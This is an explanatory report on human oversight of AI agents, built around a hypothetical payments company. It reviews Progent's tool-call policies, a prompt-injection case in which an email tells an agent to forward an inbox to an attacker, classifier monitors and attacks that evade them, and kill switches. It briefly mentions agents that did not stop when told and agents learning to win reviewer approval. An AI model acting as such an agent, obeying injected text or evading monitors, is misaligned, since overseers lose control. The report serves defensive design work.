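Shi and colleagues' system, Progent, is one of the 21. It checks every tool call against a policy, which is a list of rules. Each rule allows or forbids one tool under stated conditions and can specify whether a blocked call stops the agent, goes to a person for a decision, or returns an error message so the agent can try something else. For example, a rule might allow the payment tool if the amount is at most €10,000 and the account is on an approved list. Progent applies the "forbid" rules first, then the "allow" rules, and blocks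 any call that matches neither.

Writing a policy for every task by hand would take too long, so a language model drafts one from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. This brings back the problem that a model can be fooled. Progent deals with it by using an SMT solver, a program that settles logical questions, to compare the old and new policies. A new policy P′ is a narrowing if it allows nothing that the old policy P didn't, or A(P′) ⊆ A(P), where A(P) is the set of tool calls that P allows. Narrowings take effect at once. Any other change counts as an expansion and needs approval, so the agent's permissions can never grow without it. Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement.

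In the running example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list calls for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's Slack account, so the model that updates the policy proposes adding tools for reading email and posting to Slack. That is an expansion and requires approval. When the agent finds the user's Slack name, the model proposes allowing messages to that name only, which is a narrowing. One of the emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker. The policy has no rule that allows sending email, so Progent blocks the attempt and the agent finishes the summary. If the hidden text had also led the model to propose allowing the agent to send email, that would have been an expansion, which the approver could refuse.

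Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two collections of simulated attacks. On AgentDojo, which covers banking, travel, Slack and office work, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents performed their legitimate tasks about as well as before. Progent also helped Claude Sonnet 4, which already resisted most attacks, by lowering the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 6.8% to 0.5%.

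Most of the protection came from the model's first draft of the policy, which cut successful attacks on AgentDojo to 2.5% without later updates. The guarantee against unapproved expansion did not contribute, because in the main experiments Progent approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the reviewer was rarely interrupted. Progent with human review is therefore partly a system of human approval, in which the person approves changes to the rules instead of individual actions.

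*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises several objections to Progent. Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and people often make mistakes when they write rules by hand. It controls only tool calls, so it does nothing about false statements in the agent's written answer. An attacker's text might also lead the update mechanism to loosen the policy. The solver detects any loosening, but that protects the user only if the approver rejects the change.

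Progent has another gap that matters for the payments company. The conditions in its rules, as Shi and colleagues define them, refer only to the current tool call. A rule can compare €9,900 with €10,000, but it can't add up the past hour's payments, so all 60 payments in the earlier example would pass. The company could use Progent to control which tools and accounts the agent may use, but it would still need a running total in the payment service.

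### Objections to fixed limits

Critics argue that rules written in advance fit later cases badly. Wang and colleagues say that users can't list every permission a task will need, because new steps emerge along the way. Many decisions also depend on meaning, which a list of forbidden commands doesn't capture. For example, whether an agent may safely delete all the temporary files in a folder depends on how the owner uses them. Automation has not solved the problem. In AgentSpec, a system that Wang and colleagues cite, a language model wrote the rules but found only about 71% of the necessary ones. Yan's experiment, described in a later section, also had discouraging results when ordinary users set their own rules.

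The objection is strong against detailed rules for separating good actions from bad ones, but much weaker against caps, which limit the loss from events that nobody predicted. The company doesn't need to imagine a particular fraud to decide that €50,000 of unapproved payments in an hour is too much. Blocking by default helps similarly, because an action that nobody considered when writing the rules fails or goes to a person. Some rules will still be wrong for a while. When annual insurance premiums fall due in the same week, the finance director can raise the cap until Friday, and the software can then restore it automatically.

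A tool's name also may not reveal what it does. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, distinguish the action a model selects from the permission the system exercises. A mouse click can be trivial or can confirm a deletion, and one typed command can affect files, networks and other programs. At the payments company, a tool named "update supplier" sounds clerical but can change where every future payment to that supplier goes.

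Yan measured how often this causes errors. Yan had a language model sort 120 tools by consequence, such as spending or deleting, based on their names, descriptions and input formats, then compared its labels with those of three human annotators. In a simulation in which the user had banned a category of action, the software failed to stop 14% of the tools in that category and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending uncertain cases to a person reduced the misses only to 11%, because the model gave high confidence to most of its mistakes. Yan concludes that such a classifier is not reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own.

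This is a serious problem for a general assistant that connects to hundreds of unfamiliar tools. But a payments agent has perhaps six, and the company's staff can read the code of each and classify it by hand. They can also set the limit in the payment service itself, which receives the amount and account number of every payment, so the cap works regardless of the name of the tool that sent the request.

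The third complaint is that tightly limited agents are of little use. Wang and colleagues contrast two coding agents, Codex, which runs in a container without network access and is safe but obstructive, and Aider, which has no sandbox and is unobtrusive until something goes wrong. Shi and colleagues' results suggest that the trade-off depends partly on how precise the limits are. They compared Progent with a defence that removes whole tools from the agent before it starts. Removing tools made the agent worse at its job and let more attacks through, because each tool was either fully available or missing. Progent's rules about the values in a tool call avoided much of this loss.

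Before switching on a cap, a company can estimate how much delay it would cause by running last year's payments through it and counting how many it would have held. Three held payments would add almost no delay, but if the cap would have held 300, the threshold is too low or the company has misjudged its usual payments. *AI Security Priorities* suggests reducing delays further by letting agents act provisionally and undoing the action if a person later refuses permission. This works for a change to a supplier's record that has not yet affected a payment, but it works for payments only while the company can still recall them.

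Limits are weakest against harm that stays within them. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that use only the permissions a task legitimately needs from Progent's scope. Suppose a dishonest supplier, already on the allowlist, bills the company €9,000 a week for work it never did. Every payment goes to an approved account and is below every cap, and after a year the supplier has collected €468,000.

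## The case for supervision with power to intervene

A person who looked at the dishonest supplier's account after a month would see four payments of €9,000 and no delivery records. The company would have lost €36,000 by then, instead of the €468,000 it loses in a year. No single payment stood out and no cap blocked the payments, but the pattern is clear from the whole account. Supporters of supervision would therefore let an agent run, have people watch for exceptions, and give those people the power to stop the agent and undo its work.

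Supervisors can also use signals that are too uncertain for a fixed limit. Suppose software compares the supplier's name on each invoice with the name on the bank account. Many firms trade under another name, so blocking every mismatch would hold up a lot of legitimate payments, but three mismatches in five minutes are worth a supervisor's attention.

### Why people cannot approve every step

The 2026 Singapore Consensus sets out AI safety research priorities and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report on agents (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) gives ten principles for managing them. Principle 10, on human oversight, begins with the claim that people cannot approve each action once agents carry out long, complex chains of them. According to the principle, people should instead decide at defined points, which depend on how risky, reversible and sensitive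 an action is. They can still use approval, along with live monitoring, batch review and oversight assisted by other AI systems.

One person could just about approve the payments agent's 400 payments a day, but each payment is the last of several steps. If the agent makes five tool calls per invoice, a reviewer who had to approve every call would get 2,000 requests a day, which would take 22 hours at 40 seconds each. Coding agents have the same problem. Vorwerck (2026) observes in *Running auto mode in production* that reviewing every command becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel.

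The FSB's June draft preferred human-in-command oversight for agents for this reason, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*. In one of the draft's case studies, a large bank's systems monitor more than 80 million signals a day for fraud. An agent proposes new detection rules, and analysts approve each one before it goes live. This is the most hands-on form of oversight in the draft, yet the analysts approve only the rules, not the millions of decisions that follow from them.

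### How people supervise agents in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent. New users let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, on about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users (a turn is a stretch of work the agent does without human input). Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching and stepping in when something needs correction.

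That reading is plausible, but users also interrupt for reasons other than catching a mistake. Anthropic classified 32% of interruptions as users supplying missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users wanted to do the next step themselves. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more guidance. The data show that these users stay involved, but don't measure how many harmful actions they stop.

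Anthropic adds that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test and compare results before releasing them. An accounts clerk cannot test a payment this way before sending it.

The study also covers 998,481 tool calls by agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 73% seemed to have a human in the loop in some way. Only 0.8% seemed irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 calls. Claude made these classifications, and because it sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, Anthropic treats the figures for involvement as upper limits. The irreversible share would be much higher for the payments agent. If it makes five tool calls per invoice, one in five releases money that the company can't recall after half an hour.

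Anthropic concludes from this that regulators should ask whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively, rather than require them to approve every action. Such a requirement, it argues, would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells agents and benefits when customers let them run, but its argument against approving every action is sound. The argument doesn't rule out the triggers described earlier, which send a reviewer 30 requests a day, so a company can accept it and still require a phone call before any change of bank details.

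### Autonomy that an agent earns

Under Principle 10, a company relaxes its approval requirements once an agent has proved reliable. Bengio and colleagues call this graduated autonomy and want developers to base it on performance data instead of fixing a level at the start. There are stages between requiring approval for every action and requiring it for none. OpenAI's Operator, for example, asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, works on sensitive sites such as email only while the user watches, and declines some high-risk tasks.

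A statistical rule of thumb can help decide how long an agent's record needs to be. If an agent makes no errors in n independent cases, one can be about 95% confident that its error rate is below 3/n. After a first day of 400 payments without errors, the payments agent's error rate could still be as high as 0.75%, or three wrong payments a day. After 15 days and 6,000 payments without errors, the upper limit falls to 0.05%, or one wrong payment every five days.

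In the same 15 days, the agent has handled only 150 changes of bank details, so up to 2% of those could be wrong. That is also up to one error every five days, but a wrong change redirects every later payment to that supplier. The same record might therefore justify raising the payment threshold while keeping the rule on bank details unchanged.

The calculation holds only if somebody checked the 6,000 payments, since unchecked payments may contain errors that nobody noticed. Future payments must also resemble past ones. A fraudster will try to make them differ, and fifteen days of honest invoices are little evidence of how the agent handles a forged one.

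Companies should also be able to reduce an agent's autonomy. According to Principle 7 of the companion report, an agent that keeps information between sessions may no longer behave as it did when the company approved it. After a new model, a new tool or an emergency stop, the company could return the payments agent to the previous stage until it has built up a new record. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that regulation has not caught up with how companies grant and adjust autonomy, so for now a company has to write these rules itself.

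### From the first signal to the restart

Suppose an update to the agent's model makes it confuse suppliers with similar names. From ten o'clock, it pays the right amounts to the wrong suppliers. Each account is on the allowlist, each payment is about €400, and the hourly total stays well below the €50,000 cap. The payments don't trigger an approval or exceed a limit, so the company depends on its supervisors to catch the error.

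The payment service logs each tool call, the invoice behind it and the account that received the money. This record should come from outside the agent, since an agent that has confused two suppliers will report that it paid the right one. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes a software layer between agents, tools and data that enforces policy and produces the audit events. Bengio and colleagues also want monitoring that runs independently of the agent.

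At 10:05 the third name mismatch in five minutes sets off an alert. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes this use of monitoring, in which detection triggers either an automated safeguard or human review.

A second AI system does the first review of the alert, which takes a minute. It compares the payments with the orders and finds no innocent explanation.

At 10:06 the duty clerk gets a message showing the mismatched names side by side. If the clerk doesn't respond, the message escalates to a deputy.

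*Human decision.* The clerk opens it at 10:09, checks two of the invoices and concludes at 10:13 that the agent is at fault.

The clerk presses stop, and at 10:14 the payment service starts refusing the agent's requests. Supervisors can also intervene without stopping the agent completely. IBM's AGENTSAFE framework, which Bengio and colleagues describe, has a "containment ladder" that starts by limiting the rate of tool calls, then isolates sensitive resources, and ends with a kill switch. In Claude Code, a user can also redirect the agent mid-task.

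The agent's logins should be revoked when its work ends. Otherwise, a scheduled job might restart it with full access to the bank. The Asian Banker reported that the FSB's draft recommended systems that can change or revoke an agent's permissions in real time.

In the safe state, unsent payments stay in the queue, and supplier records with unconfirmed changes return to their old values. If someone releases the queue before the records are restored, the money goes to the wrong accounts.

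*Reversal.* The clerk recalls all 14 payments, including any correct ones, because sorting them would use up the recall window. The company can pay the correct ones again later. Google Cloud has called for "undo stacks", which bundle an agent's actions so that a person can reverse them as one unit. For this agent, a bundle might contain the payment, the entry in the accounts and the email telling the supplier that money is on its way. Nobody can unsend the email, so reversing it would mean sending a correction.

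The head of accounts payable allows the agent to restart once somebody has found the cause and tested the repair. The duty clerk should not make this decision, because the clerk is also taking calls from suppliers. After a three-hour stop, about 170 small payments worth €68,000 are waiting. This exceeds the hourly cap, so the agent has to work through them gradually. It might also need approval for every payment on the first day.

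### Fourteen minutes or forty

Detecting the problem, deciding what to do and stopping the agent took 14 minutes in this example. The agent released 14 payments, the oldest 14 minutes ago, and the company can still recall all of them.

Now suppose that the alert requires 15 mismatches and arrives at 10:25. The clerk is at lunch, reads it at 10:37 and stops the agent at 10:40, after it has released 40 payments. The first ten are past the 30-minute window and therefore final, so about €4,000 has gone to suppliers who may not return it. At one payment a minute, the number of final payments is the number of minutes from the first payment to the stop, minus 30, or zero if the clerk stops the agent within half an hour.

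These figures assume that the clerk can recall all the payments at once. If each recall takes two minutes on the bank's website, the clerk in the first case can still recall all 14 by starting with the oldest. In the second case, more payments become final while the clerk works. Even in the best order, the clerk can recall only 14 of the remaining 30, which brings the total number of final payments to 26. A button that recalls every payment made since a chosen time would help this company more than a faster stop button.

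Most of the difference between the two cases comes from the alert, which arrived 20 minutes later, and from the clerk's lunch break. Reuters quoted a warning from the FSB's draft that agents may stray from a firm's intentions without staff noticing or being able to intervene quickly. For the payments agent, noticing takes longer than intervening, so effort spent on noticing problems sooner would help most.

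The company can also let software pause the agent and have a person decide afterwards. A pause at 10:06, right after the automated review, would have left six payments to recall instead of 14. A mistaken pause would delay a few invoices by minutes, which hardly matters when most aren't due for weeks.

### How good is an automated first review?

The best-documented example of such supervision is Claude Code's auto mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that a classifier, an AI system that sorts actions into safe and risky, checks each tool call in place of the user. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve each action.

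Users had been approving 97% of the permission requests they saw. To compare people with the classifier, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, separately built attacks to get past the classifier. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and the miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

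Automated review did much better than routine clicking in these results, but they come from Anthropic, which sells the product, and the testers were not protecting their own code. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about the security of AI tools, accepts that confirmation fatigue is real and that the classifier is the better solution. He wants more independent confirmation, however, because the classifier still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He also describes an attack that he doubts any version could stop, in which the agent follows the instructions for an ordinary software test and runs a package that secretly steals data. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems.

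A payments company can't assume that the 89% carries over to invoices, and it also has to consider false alarms. Suppose its automated reviewer did catch 89% of wrong payments and wrongly flagged 2% of good ones. If one of the week's 2,000 payments was wrong, the clerk would get about eight alerts a day instead of 400 payments to approve, but there would be about 40 false alarms for each real one.

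To be safer, the first reviewer should work from amounts, account numbers and delivery records and not read the invoice text, which may contain hidden instructions. It should also be able to pause a payment but not release one that a rule has held, so that its mistakes delay payments rather than lose money. The company shouldn't rely on the agent's own account of its thinking either. Monitoring an agent's visible reasoning is becoming less dependable, according to both AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) and OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026).

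### One task, one agent or the whole fleet

"Stop the agent" can mean several things, and the oversight document has to distinguish them. If one invoice looks odd, a clerk should pause that task and let the agent continue with the others. If the agent is confusing supplier names, the clerk should stop the agent entirely, since the next invoice is as likely to go wrong as the last. If several agents share the faulty model, or the agent has started sub-agents, the company may have to stop them all.

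| Intervention | Who may act | By what control | How fast | Who covers absences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause one task | Any accounts-payable clerk | A hold on that invoice in the payment service | One minute | Any colleague on shift |
| Stop the payments agent | The duty clerk | The payment service refuses its requests and cancels its logins | One minute from the decision | A named deputy; if neither answers within five minutes, software pauses the agent |
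| Stop all agents and sub-agents | The head of accounts payable or the IT duty manager | The login system cancels every agent's credentials and blocks new agents | Five minutes from the decision | The finance director, or the on-call engineer at night |

These entries are illustrative, and the times are only targets until a stop drill confirms them. The fleet stop is normally reserved for managers because a mistaken one causes the most disruption. Wrongly pausing an invoice delays it by a few minutes, whereas a fleet stop might also halt the agents that handle customers' orders. Still, one person must be able to order it alone. If two managers had to agree, the company would need to be able to reach both within minutes, at any hour.

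A company that stops the main agent but not its sub-agents gains little. Ten sub-agents that each release one payment a minute would send 140 payments in the 14 minutes of the first example. If ordinary payments had already used €22,800 of the shared hourly cap, the payment service would start holding payments after seven or eight minutes. Supervision therefore works better when combined with limits, because a cap restricts the damage while the clerk is still reading the alert.

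A fleet stop also requires a list of what is running. Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic's Managed Agents service helps by limiting how many agents can work at once in a session and how far they can delegate. They leave to future work a full procedure for retiring agents, including how to revoke credentials and end sub-agents and background tasks. A company can't yet copy that part of its document from a standard.

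### When a stop comes too late

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that kill switches and rollbacks will work well for agents. A kill switch shuts a system down when predefined events occur, but an agent in a new situation may do something nobody foresaw. A rollback needs a clearly defined safe state, which may not exist after an irreversible action. Agents can also act at superhuman speed, especially when several interact. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or similar control that halts them in a safe state. Gardhouse and colleagues call it naive to assume that people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time, or that halting and reversing its actions is technically feasible.

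Intervention depends only partly on foresight, because an alert can respond to an effect whose cause nobody predicted. The name check would catch a faulty update, a forged invoice or a corrupted database, even if nobody had thought of all three. A person can also stop the agent because something looks odd, without any alert. But an alert can only respond to effects that are measured. If the agent began to offend suppliers with curt emails, no figure in the payment service would change.

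The company can often choose how fast its agent acts. It could hold every payment for 20 minutes before release. In the 40-minute case, the agent would then have released only 20 of its 40 payments, the oldest 20 minutes ago, and the company could recall all 20. Invoices can nearly always wait 20 minutes. An agent that trades shares or defends a network against an attack can't wait, so the objection still holds for such agents. They need automatic limits that act as fast as the agents do, and people can adjust those limits only between incidents.

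Claims about safe states should be more modest. Bengio and colleagues define interruptibility as the ability to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent safely at any point, with controls that the agent can't tamper with. This is a sensible design goal, and reports of agents that did not stop when told to are a good reason to put the controls outside the agent. But a company can't always reverse what an agent has done. For example, nobody can take back a confidential file once the agent has emailed it. Supporters of supervision should concede this and require approval before such actions or block them altogether. Principle 10 allows for that, since it makes the form of oversight depend on whether an action is reversible.

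Gardhouse and colleagues also warn that effective oversight can require so many resources that it defeats the purpose of an autonomous agent. Supervision takes less time than approving every step, but only because people review far less. Eight alerts a day, at three minutes each, take 24 minutes. The time saving depends on a clerk still treating the next alert with some suspicion after dismissing 40 about trading names since Monday.

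## The case against relying on human overseers

After dismissing 40 false alarms about trading names, a clerk may well dismiss the next alert too, even if it is real. Sceptics of human oversight expect this, so they want proof before anyone counts the clerk as a safeguard. Some would also deny agents certain powers, no matter who oversees them. The sceptics' three main arguments rest on different premises, so a company can accept one without the others.

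### An oversight rule can excuse a flawed system

Governments often permit a doubtful algorithm on condition that a person oversees it. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents that call for such oversight, including some on scores that predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Twenty of the documents restrict decisions that a machine makes alone. Fourteen stress that officials may overrule the algorithm, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. Green's argument has three premises:

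1. Oversight rules lead governments to accept algorithms that they should have repaired or rejected.
2. People can't reliably do the job that the rules give them. In most of the research Green reviewed, they trusted wrong outputs or overruled the algorithm in ways that made decisions worse.
3. When harm follows, the rules direct blame at the official who used the algorithm and away from the people who chose it.

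If all three hold, the public would be better off if the government had refused to use the algorithm at all.

Green's best example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing. The court worried about the score's errors and biases but relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that the score is useful only if it changes some sentences, in which case all the court's worries return. A company reasons in a similar way if it buys a payments agent because the agent reads invoices better than its clerks, then assures its auditors that the clerks will catch the agent's mistakes.

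The premise that people can't oversee the system is weaker for the company than for the court. Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions, which nobody can check at the time, whereas a clerk can check a change of bank details by telephoning the supplier and so learn a fact that the agent didn't have. The premise about lower standards is no weaker, because a finance director who knows that a clerk approves every change may ask fewer questions about how the agent handles forged letters.

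Green would replace these rules with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would have to justify in writing why the algorithm suits the decision and show evidence that people can oversee it. It could use the algorithm only after public review and approval. Green suggests testing the oversight with laypeople first, then with the staff who will do the work, and monitoring it after launch. For a company's accounts department, the board can play a part similar to the public's. The oversight document would then bar the agent from releasing payments until its reviewers have passed a test using the company's own invoices and screens, with a pass mark set by the board in advance. If they fail, the company would have to redesign the review or reduce the agent's authority, not just tell the reviewers to be more careful.

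### The person who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes how a human operator with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation. The term refers to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off backup pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and part of the core melted. The control room had no direct display of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had also known for weeks about trouble with a clogged pipe and had kept the reactor running, yet newspapers blamed the accident on human error.

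Elish found a similar pattern after a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software failed to recognise the woman, and the Volvo's own automatic braking was off whenever Uber's software was driving. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Elish objects that the inquiry tends to stop with the human operators. She doesn't claim that they did nothing wrong. The driver may have been watching a television show, and the operators at Three Mile Island certainly made the accident worse.

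The blame does not always fall on the operator. In the 1980s, software errors in a radiation machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses, and the lawsuits and headlines focused on the machine and its manufacturer. Elish notes that the technicians could not see the malfunction, and that it had been under investigation for months before the public heard of it.

If a forged change of bank details gets through at the payments company, investigators in a hurry could use the approval log to find within a minute which clerk approved it. But the log doesn't show who chose the agent, who cut the review team from three people to two, or who ignored a clerk's complaint about the screen. The company should record those decisions too, with the evidence behind them.

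Financial regulators have also warned that human oversight of individual outputs is an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI, Alexander reported in May 2026. They wanted firms to make someone responsible for the integrity of the whole process instead, as firms would have done before they used AI. A month later, in *Agents of change*, a speech to central bankers, Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England (2026) said that it was probably unrealistic to expect a person to oversee every action an agent takes, and that finance may need more sophisticated rules for governance and accountability.

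Breeden's argument, like Anthropic's similar one, doesn't rule out requiring approval for the riskiest actions. Not everyone in the industry thinks a kill switch could replace that approval. Breeden co-chairs a consortium of financial firms, technology companies and academics. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February record that some members asked whether a kill switch might itself block payments across the financial system.

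For the payments company, the entry might read: "The finance director answers for the whole payments process, including the number of requests each reviewer receives, the agent's limits and the results of every test." The director needs matching powers, such as hiring reviewers and suspending the agent, and the provider must give notice of model updates. Otherwise the company has only shifted blame from the reviewers to a director who also has too little control to prevent failures.

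### How supervision wears away skill

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which discusses chemical plants, power stations and aircraft, argues that more reliable automation leaves its supervisors less prepared for its failures. People lose skills they don't use, and they can't keep watching closely when almost nothing happens. Automation takes away their practice and makes trouble rare, but it still leaves them the problems that designers could not automate, which tend to be the hardest.

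Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people can maintain effective visual attention for only about half an hour. The payments agent runs for six hours and forty minutes a day, so a clerk who watches its dashboard throughout is no safeguard for most of that time. Managers in Bainbridge's day tried to enforce attention by making operators keep a log, but she observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She also warned that the early automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that their successors would not have those skills. A clerk who paid invoices by hand for ten years may sense that a letter is wrong, but a colleague who has only approved an agent's requests has less experience to draw on.

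According to Green, later research divided automation bias into errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the system raised no alert, and errors of commission, in which they follow the system's advice despite evidence that it is wrong. Training reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it. Nearly three decades after Bainbridge's paper, *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) was still assessing how well designers had dealt with the problems she described.

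The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 showed how serious the loss of skill from automation can be. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, and the automation disengaged, leaving the pilots to fly the plane. Two of the three had spent most of their flying hours in Airbuses, where pilots monitor more than they steer. One pilot raised the nose during a stall, when he should have lowered it, and 228 people died. Yet Elish, who describes the crash, also says that automation has made flying significantly safer overall. The harm from lost skill can therefore be smaller than the benefit of automation.

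### When tired reviewers train the agent

In August 2026, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi applied this history to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They summarise their position as "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that agents are harder to supervise than earlier machines because the overseer is often also the user, who is trying to finish a job while following plans, tool calls and explanations that appear faster than anyone can read.

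They also describe a way in which poor oversight could make the agents themselves worse:

1. A tired reviewer approves requests quickly if the explanation sounds fluent.
2. The developer counts approvals as a sign of success and uses them to train or evaluate the model.
3. The model learns to produce what gets approval, such as confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim.
4. Reviewers find even less to question, and their approvals become less informative still.

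This could happen wherever approval is used as a proxy for correctness, even if no developer intends it. But Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as a possibility and have not measured it from end to end. Some of their evidence of mental decline is also thin, such as programmers' own accounts of losing concentration and an early study of brain activity in people who used language models to write essays. Neither measures how many bad actions a reviewer misses.

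The company can break the loop at the second step by asking its provider whether customers' approvals are used in training. It should also watch its own staff. If the IT team keeps rewriting the agent's instructions until clerks stop refusing its requests, the team may create the same loop without retraining anything.

Mitchell and colleagues divide the remedies between developers, who shape what the reviewer sees, and deployers, who organise the work. The payments company could adapt several of them:

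| Remedy | Who provides it | At the payments company |
|---|---|---|
| Decide before seeing the advice | Developer | The clerk records a decision on a large payment, then sees the agent's recommendation |
| Questions at risky moments | Developer | The screen asks which document confirms the account number |
| Breaks and rotation | Deployer | Nobody reviews for more than 30 minutes at a stretch |
| Practice without the agent | Deployer | Each clerk processes ten invoices by hand every Friday |
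| Separate roles and fair incentives | Deployer | No reviewer's bonus depends on how fast the queue clears |

The main reply to Bainbridge's argument is that a company can design the work so that people stay alert. Even Green accepts that asking people for a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion can improve results. However, Mitchell and colleagues report early evidence that users dislike systems that discourage over-reliance. They also propose tracking how long reviewers spend on each request, but admit that this is workplace surveillance and that staff may learn to satisfy the measure instead of reviewing well.

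Practice takes comparatively little time. If three clerks each process ten invoices on a Friday, at five minutes an invoice, each spends 50 minutes and together they handle 30 of the week's 2,000 payments. Ordinary invoices teach little about fraud, so some of the ten should be copies of old forgeries, handled in a test system. Bainbridge recommended simulators for rare events for the same reason. She added that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training should teach general problem-solving strategies rather than set responses. The last irony she described was that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice at work.

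### Powers that stay with people

Bainbridge also wrote that failures that happen too fast for anyone to take over need a reliable automatic response. If none is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she wrote, nobody should build the process. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*.

"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" ranks AI systems on five levels, from a model whose output has no effect on what a program does next to a "fully autonomous" agent that writes and runs its own code beyond the constraints people have set. The paper argues that risks to people grow as people give up control, and that an agent able to write its own code can create processes outside any guardrail. It finds no clear benefit of full autonomy that would justify these risks, and therefore favours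 semi-autonomous agents, over which people keep some control.

Mitchell and colleagues base their conclusion more on judgement than measurement. They reviewed research and product marketing and sorted the benefits and risks under values such as privacy and safety, but they did not count accidents at each level of autonomy. Some benefits, including efficiency, can also grow with autonomy. Their summary of the levels puts any model that creates and runs new code at the top, which would include ordinary coding agents. The condition "beyond predefined constraints" is narrower and easier to defend because it does not rule out an agent that writes code inside a sandbox.

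They close with a nuclear false alarm in 1980, when computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. The example fits poorly with Green's and Bainbridge's doubts, because the human overseers succeeded. They had a second source to check, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island relied on a misleading one. This is another reason to have the clerk telephone the supplier rather than study the agent's summary more closely.

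The payments agent uses a fixed set of tools, so it falls one level below full autonomy and outside the proposed ban. But the reasoning still supports a short list of powers that the company never delegates to it:

- raising its own caps or widening its permissions;
- editing or deleting the log;
- creating a supplier;
- restarting itself after a stop;
- writing and running code on a system that holds bank credentials.

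A faulty agent with any of these powers could get around another safeguard. The company should enforce the list by withholding the tools and logins, and no reviewer should be able to grant an exception. This makes the list stricter than a rule requiring approval, which a tired manager can give with a click.

Critics reply that refusing to delegate has drawbacks, and they are right when the list of withheld powers is long. If the company kept all payments away from the agent, its clerks would have to process 400 invoices a day. At five minutes each, this would take more than 33 hours, or the working day of at least four people, who would also make mistakes. Green doesn't recommend relying on human judgement for every decision either. Withholding the five powers above adds little work because the company rarely needs to use them.

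### Is a weak reviewer better than none?

Supporters of human review also reply that a safeguard can be useful without being reliable. Green himself cites an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors.

Suppose one forged change of bank details reaches the company's reviewer each month, and each forgery that succeeds costs the company €20,000. A reviewer who catches only 30% of them saves €6,000 a month on average. Reviewing the bank-detail changes takes 50 minutes a day, or about 17.5 hours a month, so the review is worth the money unless the reviewer's time costs more than about €340 an hour.

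But this assumes the company changes nothing else. Suppose it used to ignore changes that arrived by email and, now that a person checks them, lets the agent process them. If two forgeries a month then reach the reviewer, the expected loss is €28,000, compared with €20,000 under the old rule with no reviewer. This is the false sense of security Green describes. The reviewer would have to catch at least half the forgeries to keep the expected loss from exceeding €20,000.

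## Do human reviewers stop harmful actions?

In experiments published in 2026, reviewers stopped between 14% and 76% of the harmful actions that agents proposed. The payments company needs its reviewer to catch at least half of the forged changes to bank details, so the unsafe approval rate (the share of rule-breaking proposals that reviewers approve) must not exceed 50%.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation.

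### Requests that look harmless on their own

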